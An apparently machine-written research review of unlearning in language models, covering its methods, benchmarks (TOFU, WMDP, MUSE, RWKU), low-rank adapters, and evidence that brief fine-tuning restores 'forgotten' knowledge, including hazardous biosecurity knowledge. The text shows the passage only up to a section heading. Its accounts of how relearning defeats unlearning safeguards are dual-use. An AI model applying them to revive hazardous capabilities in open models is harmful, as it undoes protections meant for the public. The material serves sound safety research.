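# Reactivation of Unlearned Knowledge in Language Models, and the Role of Low-Rank Adapters

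## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn, and what is a low-rank adapter?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. The data might be one person's records, a series of novels, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers usually do this with a short extra round of training that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Afterwards the model may fail every question about the material, but the knowledge often comes back when someone changes the model again, even for an unrelated purpose. Researchers disagree about how far this reactivation depends on the form of the unlearning change. One common form is the low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the weights that takes little computation to train.

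### Why developers want models to forget

Unlearning research grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right to be forgotten", and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) recounts that the original aim was to let people withdraw their data from the training of models. Language models make the privacy problem worse because they memorize training data. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* that outsiders can easily extract names, phone numbers and email addresses from these models. Copyright lawsuits over training text, such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, add to the pressure on developers.

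Hazardous knowledge is a different case because usually no data owner has asked for its deletion. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, note that the usual safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, leaves the answers in the model. A user who gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak") can still obtain them, which would not be possible if the model lacked the knowledge.

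### Retraining as the standard

The full training data, D, consists of the forget set, F, whose influence the developer must remove, and the retain set, R, which is everything else. Training a new model on R alone guarantees that F has no influence, because the new model has never seen it. But retraining a large model takes far too much compute, especially when deletion requests arrive every month. Developers therefore look for a procedure that uses less compute and produces a model close to the retrained one.

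*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact and approximate unlearning. Training involves chance, so a training procedure yields a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training on R. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance τ, under a stated measure that may compare either weights or behaviour. One common measure comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any single record. It requires that, for every set of outcomes, the probability that the unlearned model falls in the set is at most e^ε times the probability for the retrained model, plus a small constant δ, and that the same holds with the two models swapped. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) likewise treats retraining as exact unlearning and any method that takes less computation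 as an approximation to it.

When the experiment is small enough, researchers train a second model without the forget set, as a retrained control. This model may still answer some questions about F, because R contains the same facts in another document, and it may invent a plausible wrong answer where it has no evidence. A person requesting deletion may not want either behaviour, but Yoon and colleagues accept both and hold that an unlearned model should do the same rather than stay silent.

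One family of methods keeps the guarantee of retraining but requires less computation. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can split the data into portions in advance, save copies of the model during training, and later delete data by restarting from a copy saved before the model was trained on that data. This doesn't work for a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, so most of the literature focuses on modifying the finished weights instead.

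### Suppression and removal

Knowledge is suppressed if the weights still encode it but the model does not express it, and removed if the weights no longer encode it. A model fails a quiz on the knowledge in either case, so quiz results cannot be used to distinguish suppression from removal.

Yoon and colleagues think the field has blurred this distinction, and would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. Their example is a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's system, and must now delete that data. The model could refuse every question in the dataset and still keep the general mathematical skill it gained from it. They also criticize the common practice of scoring forgetting by ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Lower scores are taken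 to mean better forgetting, and a blanket refusal drives ROUGE towards zero. A retrained model would still produce some overlap through reasonable guesses, so a model can score lower while being further from the retrained model.

They concede that for many products it is enough for the model not to answer, but this is true only as long as nobody alters the weights. The broader use of the word is nevertheless established, and very different methods are called unlearning.

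### The main unlearning objectives

Most of these methods define a loss, a number that training reduces, with one term for the forget set and usually another that preserves performance on retained data. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a text, ordinary training minimizes −log p, and gradient ascent maximizes it on the forget set. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, training has no natural end point. Cha and colleagues show from the derivative that each step lowers the score of the correct token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the scores of all other tokens, including nonsensical ones, which harms the model's general fluency. Adding ordinary training on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference, helps somewhat, but Cha and colleagues still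 saw performance decline as the updates continued.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is a drop-in replacement that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair and treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer. If p₀ is the probability of the text under the original model, the loss is

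−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

averaged over the forget set. Here σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the push weakens as forgetting proceeds. Differentiating the formula gives its strength relative to gradient ascent: 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). This equals 1 at the start. With β at 0.1, the value that Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used, it has dropped to about 0.4 by the time the text is a million times less likely than before.

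**SimNPO** drops the original model from the formula. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that the comparison with p₀ biases NPO and makes it less effective. For a text of n tokens, their loss is

−(2/β) · log σ(−(β/n) · log p − γ)

where γ is a margin that practitioners often set to zero. Dividing by n puts long and short texts on the same footing. Fan and colleagues report better results than NPO on three benchmarks, but *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) identifies a cost: no part of the forget term holds the model near its starting point, and in that paper's experiments SimNPO often drifted away and lost much of its general ability, even with a retain term.

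**Training towards refusals** teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The training targets the model's replies, and the weights may still encode the answers much as before. Yoon and colleagues therefore class it as policy training.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output. Li and colleagues pick a layer and a fixed random direction u. For each token of hazardous text, the forget term is ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation at that layer and c is a scaling constant, so training pushes the activations towards a large, meaningless vector. For ordinary text, the retain term ‖h − h₀‖² keeps the activations close to their original values h₀. Training updates only the weights of three neighbouring layers.

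On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although the model also lost the ability to answer questions on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. This is fairly weak evidence of removal, because a linear probe misses information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation because it makes a model incoherent on certain inputs, and a model that had never seen the data would not behave that way.

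### Four benchmarks

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned models on these pairs, so the researchers controlled the only source of the facts. The model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the main score compares it with a model that was never trained on those authors.

WMDP, from Li and colleagues, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A good unlearning method reduces accuracy on these questions to near chance without changing scores on general tests.

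MUSE tests unlearning on two bodies of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores each method on six properties: verbatim recall, knowledge of the content, detectable traces that the data was used in training, performance on retained data, how well the method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles repeated unlearning requests.

The unlearning targets in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) are 200 famous people whom models can already answer questions about. The benchmark provides only the target's name, with no forget or retain set to train on. Its 13,131 probes include 6,984 adversarial ones, such as role-play and reversed questions.

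TOFU and MUSE both provide a retrained control to compare with the unlearned model. TOFU computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model's ratios follow the same distribution as the control's. MUSE measures how well an attacker can distinguish the forget set from text the model never saw, and compares the result with that for the control. A method can fail by leaving the loss on the deleted text too low or by raising it too high, because an abnormally high loss also reveals that the text was in the training data. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried avoided severe leakage of this kind.

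WMDP and RWKU have no such control, so a good score on them is evidence that the knowledge was suppressed but does not establish whether it was removed. The same applies to TOFU results when researchers omit the comparison with the control, which Yoon and colleagues say happened in several later papers.

### Low-rank adapters

Any of these objectives needs a way to change the weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

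W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Developers choose r, the rank of the adapter, to be much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. Yang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) that training normally begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

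A 4096 by 4096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W contains. The product BA is the same size as W and can alter every weight in it, but the rank limits how varied these changes can be. The matrix A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction acts in at most 16 independent directions.

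Adapters are relevant to reactivation because a developer can use one to carry out the unlearning, and someone else can later use one to fine-tune the unlearned model. An adapter can change the weights in only a limited number of directions, which can hinder unlearning. When Cha and colleagues applied gradient difference through a plain adapter to a small model, GPT-Neo-125M, the model did not sufficiently forget 32 text sequences within 20 passes over the data. Training longer or faster made it forget them but impaired its reasoning and dialogue. Their method, which starts with an adapter built from the weights that matter most to the forget set, came close to the results of full fine-tuning.

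Developers can keep a trained adapter separate from the model or merge it into the weights. A separate adapter is a small file stored beside the base weights, and the system adds its contribution each time the model runs. Developers can swap it for another or switch it off. To merge an adapter, they compute W′ once and store it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original and has no separate adapter file. Both methods produce the same outputs, apart from rounding.

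For unlearning, though, it matters whether the adapter is kept separate or merged. With a separate adapter, the base weights still contain everything, so the knowledge is suppressed by design, and Qiu and colleagues point out that deactivating the adapter can recover it. This may be acceptable when a company runs the model on its own servers and users have no access to the weights, but it offers little protection once the company publishes them. After merging, the adapter can no longer simply be deactivated, but merging erases nothing by itself, and anyone who has kept the adapter file can subtract the update again. Whether the merged weights still encode the knowledge depends on how training changed them.

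### Three routes back

**Further training.** Fine-tuning the unlearned model, by accident or as a test, can bring back the forgotten knowledge. This is called relearning, or benign relearning if the new data does not contain the forgotten answers. For instance, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses one training set with questions about the names of TOFU authors other than the forgotten ones, to test whether the forgotten names come back.

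**Later deletion requests.** In an example from Lee and colleagues, Alice asks a company to delete her data, and Bob makes the same request 31 days later. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the company cannot wait and handle them together. It must unlearn Bob's data from a model that has already unlearned Alice's, and the second update may disturb the first.

Detaching a separate adapter removes the unlearning update it holds. Quantization can have a similar effect. It compresses a model by rounding every weight to one of a small set of values. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the rounding step, the weight may round to the same value it would have had without unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses the news and book collections of MUSE to test a low-rank method meant to make unlearning survive this rounding.

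## What kinds of further training bring unlearned knowledge back?

Researchers have brought unlearned knowledge back by fine-tuning on the forget set, parts of it, public text about related subjects, and text about entirely different people. A model that sees the forgotten answers again during this training may simply relearn them. But if it produces a fact that the new text doesn't contain and that it couldn't have guessed, the fact was probably still in its weights. Few researchers now doubt that benign relearning happens, but they disagree about whether the subject of the new text or its wording matters more.

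### The forget set, whole or in part

Fine-tuning on the forget set itself brings back the most knowledge, and a few samples are enough. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on five samples from the WMDP forget set. In the best runs, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after RMU and from 29.5% to 47.4% after NPO. The original model scored 64.4%. Five samples can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so much of the gain probably came from knowledge that the weights still encoded. Ten samples from the retain set worked about as well.

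In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues made the first systematic study of relearning on text that leaves out the answers. Earlier tests had mostly used the forget data itself, which makes it hard to tell recovery from ordinary learning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten TOFU authors. They fine-tuned it on material that named only one book per author, then asked it for the other titles. For the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the new text mentioned "Promise by the Seine", and the model produced the missing title, "Le Petit Sultan".

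As a check, a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU was given the same text. It produced none of the missing titles, while the unlearned model succeeded in 40% of cases after 30 training steps. With longer training, the unlearned model did worse. At 48 steps it was offering "Promise by the River Algiers", an imitation of the title in the new text, and by 60 steps its success rate had dropped to 20%. Testing only at the end of a relearning run can therefore miss a recovery that happened midway.

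In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels and fan discussions of them, made it unlearn that material, and then had it relearn from excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after relearning. In both experiments, the success rate passed 70% when unlearning had stopped early, and it fell as unlearning went on longer. The Harry Potter result is harder to interpret because Llama-2 had already learned about the books in its original training, so no copy without that knowledge was available for comparison.

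*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger (2024) reached a similar result by having a model relearn some forgotten facts and testing it on others. The paper studies the same question in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as numerical links between entities. It compares each unlearned model with a retrained one that receives the same fine-tuning, which is a stricter check than comparing it with a model that never saw any of the data.

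### Public text on a related subject

Someone outside the company that did the unlearning may not have the forget set, but can usually find public text on the same subject easily. For the WMDP benchmark, Hu and colleagues had a GPT model write general background related to 15 of the questions and filtered out passages that contained an answer. They asked the models 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and relearning on the background text raised it to 6.2, about the level of the original model.

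After unlearning with RMU, relearning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%, but it raised the grade for written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with the original 5.92. Most of the written answers were still a single token repeated over and over, so how well RMU withstood relearning depends on which test one uses.

The most convincing of these experiments tests verbatim text. The researchers made Llama-2-7b-chat memorize a few paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn them. Next, they trained it on a machine-written summary of the main characters that contained none of the novel's sentences. They then gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and compared its continuations with the book. These overlapped with the book much more than the unlearned model's did, most clearly when the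 unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO, and some matched it word for word. A model could not reconstruct the novel's exact sentences from a character summary, though it could guess Hermione's name from general knowledge of the series.

### The "Anthony Mark" experiment

To find out why this works, Hu and colleagues tested a simplified case using first names. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b until it had memorized lists of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They then made the model unlearn lists of male names until it no longer produced the pair. For relearning, they trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the text. Finally, they gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often "Mark" came next.

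One half of the pair brought back the other more easily when the original association was stronger. When the pair had occurred seven times in the lists, "Mark" returned in 8% of cases after 7 relearning steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three occurrences, it returned in only 23% of cases after 17 steps, and with one occurrence it never returned.

Their explanation is that methods such as gradient ascent suppress one token at a time, which does not necessarily break the link between "Anthony" and "Mark". Once relearning made "Anthony" likely again, the probability of "Mark" also rose, although no relearning example had trained the model to produce that word.

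Hu and colleagues also tried other relearning texts on the same model. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of female names did so in 20% of cases, and gibberish in 9%. They conclude that relearning works better the more closely the text relates to the forgotten material. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in only 9% of cases, the same as gibberish, even though it contained the key word. The female names did not include the key word, but they came in lists like the forgotten ones. These results would fit an explanation based on the text's form at least as well as one based on its subject.

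### The dispute over BLUR

Members of the same group then built a benchmark to measure how much relatedness matters. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, prepared three relearning sets for each of three forgetting tasks. The closest set contained passages about Harry Potter himself, background to the WMDP questions, or, for the famous people in RWKU, text about films and celebrities. The middle set covered wizards and magic, college biology, or car brands. The third was always Lorem Ipsum, the mock-Latin filler that designers use as placeholder text. The score is ROUGE-L, here the share of the original model's answer that reappears in the new answer. After gradient ascent and one pass through each set, the scores were:

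| Forgetting task | Unlearned | Closest set | Middle set | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| WMDP | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| RWKU | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

BLUR attributes this ordering to the topic of the text. The RWKU results fit that explanation poorly, because text about car brands restored answers about celebrities almost as well as text about other celebrities did, and slightly better after NPO. Not all relearning helps, since filler lowered the RWKU scores for every method tested. The closest Harry Potter set also contains the answer to one of the test questions, which asks for Harry's date of birth.

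*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies two larger problems. The relearning sets differ in size, and one pass through a larger set takes more training steps, so some sets had more opportunity to change the model. Recovery also rises and falls during a run. On WMDP after NPO, the closest and middle sets got the same number of steps in one pass, but the middle set was ahead after two steps. The researchers reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every set within a task, measured recovery at each step, and kept the best score.

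Most of the advantage of related text then disappeared. The middle set often did nearly as well as the most closely related one, and on Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the others. The paper attributes this to wording, because the three Harry Potter sets resemble the forgotten questions to nearly the same degree (0.189, 0.177 and 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1). Differences this small are weak evidence for any cause. On WMDP and RWKU, the sets rank in the same order by wording similarity as by closeness of topic, so those tasks cannot separate the two. The reanalysis considerably weakens the case that topic matters, but showing that wording matters needed an experiment designed to test it.

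### Same topic against same form

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* runs such an experiment on TOFU's question-and-answer pairs. It starts from a Llama-2-7b-chat model trained on all the TOFU authors and unlearns ten of them. The target questions ask for a forgotten author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. One relearning set shares the targets' topic and contains other questions about the same ten authors, such as questions about their genres and awards. The second set shares the targets' form and contains full-name questions about authors in the retain set.

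To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into the other. If that number is d, the similarity of two sentences s₁ and s₂ is

1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where |s| is the length of a sentence in characters. The same-form set averaged 0.4513 against the targets and the same-topic set 0.2349. Two measures based on grammar ranked the sets in the same order.

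They used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB to unlearn the authors. SCRUB alternates between training steps that push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and steps that keep its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Relearning ran for up to 47 steps, and only an exact full name counted as a success.

The same-form questions restored more names than the same-topic questions under all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic questions restored no names, however long relearning continued, while the same-form questions began to restore them within a few updates. SCRUB had suppressed the names soonest, but the same-form questions restored them completely. In one series of measurements, the same-form set recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while the same-topic set stayed at zero.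 Phi-1.5 was also vulnerable to same-form questions. Models trained to refuse, rather than unlearned, recovered fastest, regaining almost everything within a few steps.

A retrained control recovered nothing from either set, so neither set supplied the answers. This is more surprising for the same-topic set, which contains the forgotten names. However, its questions give the name and ask for a detail of the author's life, whereas the target questions give the details and ask for the name. The same-form questions also ask for a name from details, so training on them gives practice in the target task as well as its phrasing. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

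### Stock phrases and names

The proposed explanation concerns what unlearning suppresses. A typical target answer begins with a stock phrase, "The full name of the author born in …", and ends with the name. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls the phrase the template and the name the keyword, and measures

loss ratio = (average loss on template tokens) / (average loss on keyword tokens)

where the loss is −log p. A ratio near 1 means that the model finds both parts about equally unlikely. During unlearning the ratio climbed steadily, so training was making the phrase improbable faster than the name. Since the phrase recurs across the forget set, it receives the same push again and again. Relearning on same-form questions restores the phrase, and the name follows, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

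A simple test supports this account. The researchers gave the unlearned model the opening of the answer, up to where the name should come. Without any relearning, it supplied the correct name in about 90% of cases, so those names were still in its weights.

They also compared gradients, which give the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Gradients from same-form questions were much closer in direction to those from the target questions than gradients from same-topic questions were. A theoretical paper, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), reaches a compatible conclusion. According to its analysis, training on text without the deleted samples can revive knowledge if it makes the answers containing that knowledge more likely and affects them more strongly than the alternatives. Shared subject matter or shared form could produce this effect. The theory covers only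 knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, as in TOFU, not knowledge from its original training.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports two smaller experiments on that second kind of knowledge. In the first, the researchers unlearned Harry Potter from Llama-2-7b and tested ten questions of the form "What is …?". Training on BLUR's passages about Harry had little effect, although the passages wholly or partly answered five of the ten. Training on trivia questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the answers strongly and sometimes raised scores above the original model's. Recovery alone cannot explain those higher scores. The model had no chat training, so practice with questions and answers probably also taught it how to respond to a quiz.

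The second experiment tested whether relearning works better on text that resembles the forgotten text or on text that resembles the test. The forgotten passages came from a review article about enzymes. One relearning set copied the sentence structure of those passages but replaced the answers with unrelated words, and another copied the structure of the test questions. The first restored almost all the lost performance after about 24 steps, and the second restored much less, so resemblance to the forgotten text mattered more. However, the altered passages kept some of the original technical vocabulary, including the abbreviation of the enzyme's name, so they were not entirely free of the topic.

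When Hu and colleagues trained an unlearned model on general background text in English, its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP rose from 24.7% to 47.8%. The same kind of text in German raised it to 43.8%. Shared wording alone does not easily explain the German result, because German prose has few strings of letters in common with English research papers, though it can cover the same subject. Form appears to matter more than topic when the forget set repeats a few rigid sentence patterns, as TOFU's does, but the evidence still leaves a substantial role for topic in ordinary prose.

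### Paraphrasing the forget set

If repeated phrasing diverts unlearning from the names, varying the phrasing should help. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this by having GPT-4o rewrite each target question in several ways. The researchers discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or differed too little from one another. In the published examples, the rewrites change only the questions, not the answers. Average similarity between the same-form relearning questions and the forget set dropped from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

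With gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, the loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps, relearning brought back no names. Supplying the opening of the answer drew out 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. A smaller open model, Llama-3-8B, wrote paraphrases that protected almost as well as GPT-4o's.

Unlearning did less damage to the model's other knowledge because the names disappeared in fewer steps. The average score rose from 0.161 to 0.313 on the retained TOFU authors, from 0.401 to 0.485 on real authors, and from 0.606 to 0.610 on general facts. But gradient ascent still harmed the model badly. Even with paraphrasing, the average normalized probability of correct answers about the retained authors was only 0.06.

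The relearning test used questions in TOFU's original form, which the paraphrased forget set no longer resembled. It is still unknown how well the model would hold up against questions that resemble the paraphrases. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can screen out uploads that mention a forgotten person, but it can hardly reject every dataset that asks for people's names.

### Unrelated text

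Training on text unrelated to the forget set has produced the least consistent results. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on gibberish left WMDP accuracy at 25.1%, almost the same as after unlearning. In BLUR's original scoring, training on Lorem Ipsum did not bring back knowledge of Harry Potter after unlearning by gradient ascent. In the reanalysis, which used the best step of each run, it worked about as well as related text.

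Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a clearer negative result in *Beyond forgetting*. They studied variants of RMU that either shift the activations for hazardous text along a chosen direction or remove such a direction. The direction may be random or linked to a concept such as truthfulness. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 samples from the WMDP forget set, the WMDP retain set, or Wikipedia. Small numbers of samples from either WMDP set fully restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia articles did not restore it.

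This setup differs in several ways from the experiments in which loosely related text restored unlearned knowledge. Wikipedia was also the retain data during unlearning, though the two stages used different portions of it. Unlearning had therefore trained the models to keep their activations on Wikipedia text unchanged, and further training on such text would create little pressure to reverse the changes to their activations on hazardous text. Gradient ascent and NPO lack this built-in separation between retained and hazardous text because they directly lower the probability of the forgotten text.

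The scoring also differed: Dang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while the TOFU experiments required the model to write out a name. This is unlikely to explain the failure, because for RMU, multiple-choice accuracy recovered much more readily than written answers did. The multiple-choice format should therefore have made recovery easier to detect.

The Wikipedia result also doesn't settle whether topic or form matters more. The biology papers in WMDP's retain set resemble the forgotten papers in both broad subject and writing style, while Wikipedia articles mostly resemble them in neither. Another of the paper's results fits neither explanation well. In a model unlearned with a random direction, training on five samples of forgotten cybersecurity text raised accuracy on biosecurity questions from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. Cybersecurity and biosecurity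 texts have little in common except that the same unlearning run had suppressed both. For methods of this type, the most important factor may be whether the new text triggers the change that unlearning made.

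## Why is so little training enough?

Unlearning makes an answer less likely partly by changing weights that the model also uses for ordinary text. Further training on ordinary text can change those weights back, making the answer likely again. This would explain how five samples of cybersecurity text could restore answers about biosecurity. Studies of small networks, image classifiers and language models support this account, though methods based on it have so far slowed recovery more often than they have stopped it.

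### A toy model

This simplified example has two weights and does not represent a real system. Suppose a model gives each question a score w·x, which is the sum of the question's features x, each multiplied by a weight from w. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to answer. The weights are (1, 2) and the question to forget is (3, 1). Its first feature is phrasing shared with many other questions, and its second is the fact itself. A harmless question, (3, 0), has the same phrasing but does not involve the fact.

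| Step | Change to the weights | Weights | Score of forgotten question | Score of harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | (1, 2) | 5 | 3 |
| Unlearning | subtract (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Training on the harmless question | add (1.5, 0) | (1, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3 |

Unlearning subtracts half of x from the weights, as a step of gradient ascent would. The phrasing feature is three times as large as the fact feature, so its weight changes three times as much, and each unit of change has three times the effect on the score. The phrasing weight accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points lost. Training then restores the harmless question's score to 3, which fully reverses the change to the phrasing weight. The forgotten question's score recovers to 4.5, although the fact never appeared in this training.

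A retrained control that learned only the harmless question would have weights (1, 0). It would score 3 on the forgotten question because of the phrasing, and more training on the harmless question would not change that score. The relearned model scores 1.5 points higher because unlearning barely changed the weight for the fact.

Unlearning could instead have changed only the second weight, giving (1, −3). The forgotten question would again score 0, but the harmless question would keep its score of 3, so training on it would not change the weights. The weights would also have moved 5 units from the original instead of about 1.6. Training on the forgotten question itself would still bring the answer back. In the TOFU experiments, the stock opening of each answer probably acted like the first feature and the author's name like the second.

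### Free-lunch learning in older networks

Researchers knew of a similar effect long before language models. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) describes an experiment in which people learned the layout of a scrambled keyboard and later forgot much of it. Relearning some of the letter positions improved their memory of the others. The same "free-lunch learning" occurs in linear networks, which use the scoring rule of the toy model. After a network learns two sets of associations and random noise disturbs its weights, relearning one set also improves its performance on the other. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007) explains that each association depends on all the weights, so relearning some associations pulls every weight closer to its earlier value.

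Many weight settings fit the relearned associations, and the original setting is one of them. Relearning moves the disturbed weights to the nearest setting that fits, which cancels part of the disturbance. When a network with 100 weights relearns 50 associations, this removes half of the squared disturbance on average.

The result depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp proved that if all the weights shrink towards zero by the same factor, relearning one set makes performance on the other worse on average. Simulations of networks with 100 weights gave the same result. Storing many facts in the same weights therefore does not guarantee recovery. These proofs apply to language models only by analogy, because language models are not linear and unlearning does not change their weights in either of these simple ways.

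### One shared direction can hide many facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found something closer to the toy model in a real language model. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model loses old facts while it learns new ones. In their simplified theory, the model looks up each fact with a key

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is the same for every fact, e is particular to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Training on new facts moves the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, at a speed proportional to α. This can make every old answer lose out to the new ones while the differences between the old facts remain almost intact.

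The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion weights. Teaching it new facts about invented people or real products sharply reduced its recall of facts it already knew. They then took the change training had made to each weight matrix and removed only its largest component, which acts in a single direction. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

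Further training on the new facts also brought back many of the old facts about the invented people, without repeating any of them, but it did not do the same for the products. The researchers suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it. A slower loss, specific to each fact, also built up, and removing one component did not undo it. An unlearning objective might cause more of this second kind of loss because it targets specific answers, but the experiment did not test that.

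### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in unlearned models. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set, where each token produces a vector of 4,096 numbers in every layer. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for nearly all the variance. The researchers associate them with features that many texts share, such as topic and syntax, and associate the many remaining directions, called the minor components, with details of individual texts.

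For each component vₖ, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning was reversed by relearning:

recovery ratio = ⟨h_u − h_r, vₖ⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, vₖ⟩

The activations are h_o in the original model, h_u after unlearning and h_r after relearning, and the brackets give the part of each difference that lies along vₖ. A ratio of 1 means complete reversal. Gradient ascent had mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but it reversed much less along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO and RMU, and when they unlearned through low-rank adapters.

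Their two theorems relate both findings to σₖ², the variance of the activations along vₖ. The first states that the average squared change from unlearning is proportional to σₖ², apart from a small error. The second states that after T steps of relearning

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second. Unlearning therefore puts most of its effect where later training can undo it in the fewest steps, as it did with the phrasing weight in the toy model.

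The theorems rest on four main assumptions:

- The activations respond linearly to changes in the weights, which is reasonable only while the changes are small.
- A training step on one text shifts the activations for every other text in the same way. This is exact only for infinitely wide networks.
- The unlearning loss pushes activations mainly along their dominant components.
- The relearning text has roughly the same dominant components as the forget set.

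The third assumption is doubtful for RMU, because the proof assumes that RMU's target vector is small random noise, while RMU uses a large one by design. The measured pattern also appeared with RMU, so something other than the proof's mechanism may be contributing there. The fourth assumption is consistent with the finding that related text usually restores more knowledge than gibberish does.

According to the formula, even the minor components recover if relearning continues long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that this will not happen in practice, because different texts push the minor components in different directions and the pushes cancel when training averages over a batch. This argument holds only if the minor components are specific to individual texts.

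### Unlearning along the minor components

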